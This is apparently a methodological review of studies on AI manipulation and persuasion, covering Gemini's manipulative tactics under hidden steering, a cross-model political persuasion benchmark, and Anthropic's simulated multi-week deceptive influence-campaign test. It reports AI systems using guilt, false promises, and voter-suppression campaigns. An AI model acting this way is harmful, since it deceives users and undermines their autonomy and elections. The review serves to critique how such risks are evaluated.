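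### Manipulative tactics and success

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to search Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But explicit steering was not significantly more effective on any of the four policy outcomes. They conclude that how often a model uses these tactics (propensity) doesn't consistently predict how well it influences people (efficacy), and that evaluators should measure the two separately.

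That advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is narrower than it looks. The policy results are compatible with a moderate benefit from manipulation, because the difference in the share of people who switched sides could plausibly range from about 3 points in favour of non-explicit steering to 10 points in favour of explicit steering. In finance and health, explicit steering did significantly better on three of the four opinion outcomes. The researchers counted tactics only in policy, the one domain where they had checked the language model's judgements, so we don't know whether Gemini's extra success in the other two domains came with more frequent manipulation.

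The researchers also found that appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in people's opinions and behaviour, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information correlated with more change in opinions. As with any conversation log, people's reactions could have influenced the tactics rather than the reverse, since a model may try guilt on people who are already resisting. The researchers did not adjust these results for the number of correlations they tested, and they revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

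The counts are uncertain. The language model agreed with experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases. In a small check on such cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary people agreed with the experts even less, so part of the problem is that manipulation is hard to define.

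Propensity also depends on whether the participant is real or simulated. When another language model played the participant, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, both more than twice the rates with people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. But they also note that they could give Gemini more aggressive instructions when no person would read its replies, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable.

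The rate was 1.9% when Gemini's only instruction was to help the simulated participant decide. That condition is the closest to ordinary chatbot use, where nobody has given the model a secret goal. The 8.8% figure is for a model with such a goal, so it would be wrong to report it as how often Gemini manipulates its users.

### Differences between countries

The sample included 3,590 people in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Akbulut and colleagues compared how often each outcome occurred in each domain between each pair of countries. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in only 5 of 12. (The main text reports that 9 of 14 British–American comparisons were not significant, but the appendix lists 12 comparisons, 7 of them not significant.) Indian participants were more likely to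 accept both kinds of offer in health and policy, although fewer of them strengthened their opinions.

The researchers take this as evidence that results on AI manipulation may not carry over from one region to another. But the comparisons pool chat participants and card readers, so they show that outcomes differ between countries, not that the effect of AI differs. Suppose that 30% of British card readers and 40% of British chat participants sign a petition, and that the figures in India are 50% and 60%. Signing is much more common in India, but the chat adds ten percentage points in both countries.

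To support the conclusion about manipulation, the researchers would need to estimate the difference between chats and cards within each country, and then test whether that difference varies between countries. Even if it did, culture might not be the cause, because the Indian participants considered different policies and funds, and their bonus in the policy experiments was ₹180, compared with $3 in the US. It is good practice to test a model in the countries where people will use it, and the conclusion may well be right, but these tests don't establish it.

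### Real harm and real deployment

The researchers could not ethically cause the harm they wanted to predict. This limited both the outcomes and the treatment, because their instructions to Gemini had to be milder than a determined manipulator's. Every participant also watched a video explaining the deception and had to pass a quiz about it, so the study can't show how long the changes would otherwise have lasted.

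Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They reply that any controlled experiment of this kind trades realism for control, and that deliberately harming participants is indefensible. They treat small effects as a sign that larger ones are possible, and point out that slight harm to many people can add up to serious harm to a society. They also list what they left out, including speech and video, groups of people, vulnerable users, mental health, companionship and romance.

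Their reply justifies the design, but it doesn't show that effects on a $3 bonus predict effects on someone's savings. People may be more careful when a lot of money is at stake, or easier to exploit when they are ill or desperate. The researchers note that the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The study can't establish whether Gemini would cause such harm.

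These experiments most closely resemble a company chatbot that secretly favours one product and talks to a customer who knows little about the choice and can't easily check the chatbot's claims. The study supports the claim that Gemini 3 Pro, in that role, can shift people's stated preferences about policies and investments more than a few biased cards can. It is weak evidence about how many people would act on those preferences, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet a chatbot with such instructions or keep talking to it for five turns.

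### Ranking models with live participants

Akbulut and colleagues tested one model, whereas Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried to rank several in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They recruited 19,145 people online across two experiments, and some of these people chatted with a model. Both experiments used the same two American issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants. They measured how much each model raised the share of people who agreed with its position, compared with a placebo group.

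The paper's first experiment, in August 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, in November 2025, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again. The paper concludes that Claude is the most persuasive and Grok the least, with Gemini and GPT about equal.

The top and bottom places are better established than the middle ones. On the minimum wage in the second experiment, the effects were 16.7 points for Claude, 14.5 for GPT-5, 13.6 for Gemini and 10.7 for Grok, each with a standard error of 1.4. The gap between two such estimates may need to be as large as four points to be statistically significant. Claude's 6-point lead over Grok is significant, but its 2.2-point lead over GPT-5 is not.

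The order also depends on the instructions. Each model received an instruction either simply to persuade or to concentrate on information. The latter had been the most effective instruction on average in the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. These are the results from the second experiment, averaged over both issues.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|
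| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

GPT-5 came first with the plain instruction and last with the information instruction. This difference is probably not due to chance, because the information instruction also reduced GPT-4.1's effect in the first experiment, from 17.1 points to 12.7. Claude's overall lead therefore comes from averaging the two instructions. A campaign would try both and keep whichever worked better, which would make Claude and GPT-5 nearly equal, at 20.3 and 20.4 points.

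The choice of sides also matters. When the models argued for the policies, Claude led GPT-5 by 26.2 points to 20.9. When they argued against them, the two tied at about 12. The people in these two comparisons started with different opinions, so the results don't show that AI is better at arguing for liberal policies. But a benchmark with a different mix of issues and sides could easily produce a different ranking.

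Grok 4 is useful for comparing the two experiments because it appeared under the same name in both. Its effect on the immigration question fell from 18.8 points to 12.0, and on the minimum wage from 12.7 to 10.7. In the first experiment, the models argued one fixed side to everyone, while in the second they argued against each person's own opinion. Without Grok's results, a reader might see Claude's effect on immigration fall from 22.4 to 19.3 and conclude that the newer Claude was less persuasive. Comparing scores over time requires retesting at least one old model alongside the new ones.

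Chen and colleagues rightly argue that benchmarking has to be continuous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated a year after their second experiment, and a ranking of Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not apply to those models. Willingness to persuade can also change between versions. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused to argue for things like radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request. The model that is most persuasive about the minimum wage may therefore not be the most dangerous one.

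### What developers report

In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework, and a spokesperson said that its new evaluations included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The human experiments by Akbulut and colleagues expand on results that Google first published with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind (2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation for how it tests its models for manipulation. This describes its method but doesn't establish that Google repeated the human experiments for each later Gemini model.

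Anthropic's evidence from autumn 2026 comes from simulated users and fixed prompts. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes a test in which the model runs a multi-week influence campaign on imitation social media. In one scenario it tries to reduce turnout for a candidate, and in the other it inflames divisions between groups. The platforms ban accounts and limit posting, which tests whether the model can adapt. Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training to measure ability rather than willingness.

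The model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The new model's scores fell within the range for Anthropic's higher level of concern, which covers models that can run a deceptive campaign with less than 10% human oversight, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the model scored close to the maximum and Claude simulated its targets.

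Anthropic is right that simulated users can't show whether a person would come to trust the model, but that was equally true before it ran the test. If a near-perfect score can't show that a model has reached the threshold, then no score can confirm the danger, though a low one can be reassuring. Such an inconclusive result is a reason to test the model with human participants, within ethical limits, and shouldn't reassure anyone.

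The same document reports fixed-prompt tests on elections, in which the model responded safely to 99.67% of 300 harmful requests and refused none of 300 harmless ones. These figures are useful for judging whether the model will help someone mislead voters, but they don't measure its influence on the people who talk to it. According to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's November 2026 report on the next models again has a section on influence campaigns.

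Akbulut and colleagues cite the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, as an example of a developer document that addresses manipulation or related ideas. Anyone assessing an OpenAI model for manipulation needs results from tests of that particular model, because a rule against manipulation does not measure how people respond to the model.

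### Questions to ask of any report

- Which real situation is the result meant to describe, and what would the person in it know about the chatbot?
- Did the model talk to people, to simulated users, or to nobody?
- What did the comparison group do, and could extra reading, time or understanding explain the difference?
- Could someone who ignored the model still count as a success, or someone who acted against it go uncounted?
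- What are the raw numbers behind any ratio, index or ranking?
- If the report claims that an effect differs between countries, groups or topics, does it compare the effects themselves or only the outcomes?
- Would the result change with another reasonable instruction to the model, or another issue?
- How many people left or were excluded from each group?
- What result would have led the researchers to the opposite conclusion?
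- Is the model they tested the one people are using now?
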